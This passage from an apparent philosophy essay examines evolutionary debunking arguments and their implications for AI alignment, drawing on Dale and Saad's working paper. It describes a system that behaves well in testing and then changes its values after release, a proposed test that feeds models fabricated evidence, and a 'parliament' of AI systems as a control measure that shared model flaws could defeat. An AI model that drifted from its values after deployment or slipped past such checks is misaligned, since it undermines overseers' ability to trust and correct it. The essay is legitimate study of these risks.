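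Dale and Saad doubt that views like Street's can protect morality completely from debunking. In one of their examples, someone believes that wasting food is always wrong but would, in reflective equilibrium, give up that belief after learning certain facts about its evolution. On the constructivist view, evidence for those facts is then evidence against the belief. The father might likewise stop believing in his special duty once he learned about kin selection, or the explanation might make no difference to him. Which would happen depends on him, and a model could not infer it from what most people write.

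They also point out that constructivism is itself meant to be true whatever anyone's attitudes are, which may expose it to the same kind of argument. Street anticipates this objection and imagines an alien investigator whose values are completely different from ours but who reaches constructivism by the same reasoning, which suggests that the theory does not rest on our evolved values. She admits that the example assumes the alien shares our standards for what counts as a reason to believe something.

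### If morality is a kind of cooperation

Naturalists identify moral facts with facts about the natural world, much as chemists identify water with H₂O. Suppose a norm's moral goodness is the same thing as its helping people cooperate. This claim is stronger than the one Curry and colleagues tested, which was about what people regard as good. If the stronger claim is true, recognising some moral facts would have given our ancestors a selective advantage, because cooperation helped them survive.

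A model that preserved human norms would then preserve much that was correct. Researchers could also check its verdicts against evidence about which norms sustain cooperation, rather than against opinion. If the models Kirgis tested give too little weight to loyalty, for instance, the filtering probably made them worse. The belief about parents might be right within limits, since family loyalty helps people raise children but nepotism can wreck a larger institution. Some inherited norms may also be out of date because they solved the problems of small bands but don't solve those of a city.

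Street objects that we still have to explain how we know that goodness is cooperation. Naturalists usually reach such conclusions by looking for the theory that best fits our moral judgements, which evolution has influenced. If goodness would be the same natural property whatever anyone valued, her dilemma still applies, because selection may have led us to choose the wrong property. If our attitudes determine which property goodness is, the naturalist avoids the dilemma, but Street counts the view as antirealist. Research on cooperation can therefore correct a model's moral verdicts only for people who already accept that morality is about cooperation.

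### If no moral judgement is true

J. L. Mackie defended an error theory, on which all moral judgements are false because people who make them claim a kind of objective authority that nothing has. On his view, "parents owe more to their own child" and "parents owe the same to every child" are both false, so moving a model from one answer to the other would bring it no closer to the truth.

If error theory is right, preservation passes on a mistake about morality in general rather than a bias about families. Amplification makes the partial answer more common, which replaces some false answers with others. Filtering would help only if the model stopped saying that parents owe anything to anyone, or said it as a useful fiction of the kind Joyce recommends. An error theorist can still care which answer models give, since one may lead to more neglected children than the other, but their objection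 to that answer would be that people dislike the result.

### Debunking and the alignment problem

Dale and Saad's working paper is the most direct treatment of evolutionary debunking and AI. Dale is the philosopher who defends the innate biases model. The paper concerns the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems act on appropriate values. Dale and Saad divide it into the question of which values are appropriate and the technical question of how to make systems act on them. They mostly discuss systems that are more powerful than chatbots and could cause a catastrophe if they acted on the wrong values.

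They describe four ways in which debunking arguments differ:

- *Scope.* Global arguments threaten the whole project of alignment but are arguably the least plausible, because it may be more reasonable to reject such an argument than to give up so many beliefs. Local arguments can still leave gaps. If one debunks the belief that humans have a special moral status, for example, we may no longer know how to compare humans with AIs.
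- *Room for correction.* Some arguments leave a way to repair the values they attack. If an argument does not, developers might give a system other values, or use it only where the doubtful ones are irrelevant.
- *Depth of error.* Our values may be badly wrong, or they may be roughly right but rely on crude categories.
- *Metaethics.* Some arguments threaten moral judgements only if moral truth is independent of our attitudes.

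In their discussion of depth, they expect that if our values are badly wrong, an AI system that shares them will cause a moral catastrophe, though not obviously a worse one than we cause by acting on those values ourselves. This comparison is reasonable if training preserves human values, but if training amplifies their worst features, the system could do more harm than people would.

Dale and Saad argue that developers can't avoid debunking arguments by building systems that do what people want, because people may want their systems to take account of good evidence, including evidence about where values come from. Letting people vote on a system's values wouldn't avoid the problem either, because someone has to decide whose preferences count, and a debunking argument might undermine that decision. For example, if we ignored the preferences of digital minds only because our ancestors had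 no opportunity to cooperate with them, the exclusion would look like a bias. Building systems that aim directly at what is morally right is the approach most obviously exposed to debunking.

### What training could do about debunking arguments

Dale and Saad also consider how an AI system might respond to a debunking argument. A system could behave well throughout testing, then change its values when it first encounters such an argument after release. It could also apply the argument to its own values, since it would know that evolved, imperfectly rational people chose them.

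Hiding the arguments would be difficult, because their premises are scattered throughout the training text and a capable system could reconstruct the arguments from them. The system might also infer from the arguments' absence that developers had hidden something that would justify changing its values.

The main training methods do not solve the problem on their own, in their view:

- *Imitation.* A system that imitates someone who responds badly to debunking arguments will learn to respond badly. But philosophers disagree about the right response, so developers have no agreed set of good examples.
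- *Inferring values from behaviour.* This lets a system become more capable than the people it observes, but it needs the same examples of good reasoning.
- *Human ratings.* Most people have no training in judging these arguments, and Dale and Saad think it would be foolhardy to rest a high-stakes decision on an ordinary adult's response to one.
- *Dividing the work among copies of a model.* The copies could check whether an argument is logically valid. The hard part is a tangle of questions in ethics, epistemology and science that nobody knows how to separate.

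They recommend combining these methods with training a system to ask for human approval before any high-stakes action. They also think a system that changes its values too little in response to debunking arguments is safer than one that changes them too much. A bad response to these arguments could make almost any powerful system dangerous, though a good response would not fix a system that is dangerous for other reasons.

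This is good advice about drastic changes, but it does not help with distortions a model already has. A system that never revised its inherited values would be stable, but it might stay wrong about parents, animals and punishment for as long as people used it. Human approval would not reveal the mistakes if the people giving it had the same bias.

### A parliament of AI systems

To reduce the danger of drastic changes, Dale and Saad propose giving power to a parliament of AI systems rather than a single system. The members would differ in their training data, design or instructions, and the parliament could act only if most or all of them voted for the action. A debunking argument that misled one member would probably not mislead the others, so a mistake would usually lead to inaction, which people could correct later.

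Dale and Saad suggest a small test. Developers fine-tune three copies of GPT-4 to respond as a utilitarian, a deontologist (who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their results) and a defender of common-sense morality. All three are given fabricated evidence that the belief that early death is bad has an evolutionary origin unconnected with moral truth. The three copies then vote, as members of a parliament, on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget. They are not told that the person is imaginary. The parliament passes the test if at least one member votes against the killing. Dale and Saad report no results and say that the proposal needs experiments.

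They acknowledge that the parliament suits only situations where waiting is safe, which rules out combat and motorway driving. Running several systems also costs more than running one, though they consider this minor because training costs much more. They do not know whether the approach would work against other causes of changing values.

A more serious difficulty is that three copies of one model share whatever distortions it inherited. Suppose each member would vote for a certain harmful act one time in ten. If their mistakes were independent, all three would vote for it only one time in a thousand. But if half of each member's mistakes came from a flaw in the original model that misled all three at once, they would all vote for it at least one time in twenty. Giving the members different philosophies does not guarantee different mistakes, and Dierking and colleagues found that heavy training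 can leave a model unable to take the other side when told to. Using members from different developers would be better, but they would still have learned from much of the same human writing.

The test also assumes that killing the person is wrong. Most people will grant this, but a global debunker questions that belief too. Passing the test would therefore show that the parliament is safe by our standards, but not that our standards are correct. Dale and Saad acknowledge that they are assuming someone can answer the global challenge.

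The preference for inaction also favors existing practices. If people are wrong to treat pigs as they do, a parliament that needed unanimous agreement would let that treatment continue as long as one member shared the human bias. Dale and Saad accept some delay because people can correct a mistaken failure to act later, but the correction would come too late for the pigs already killed.
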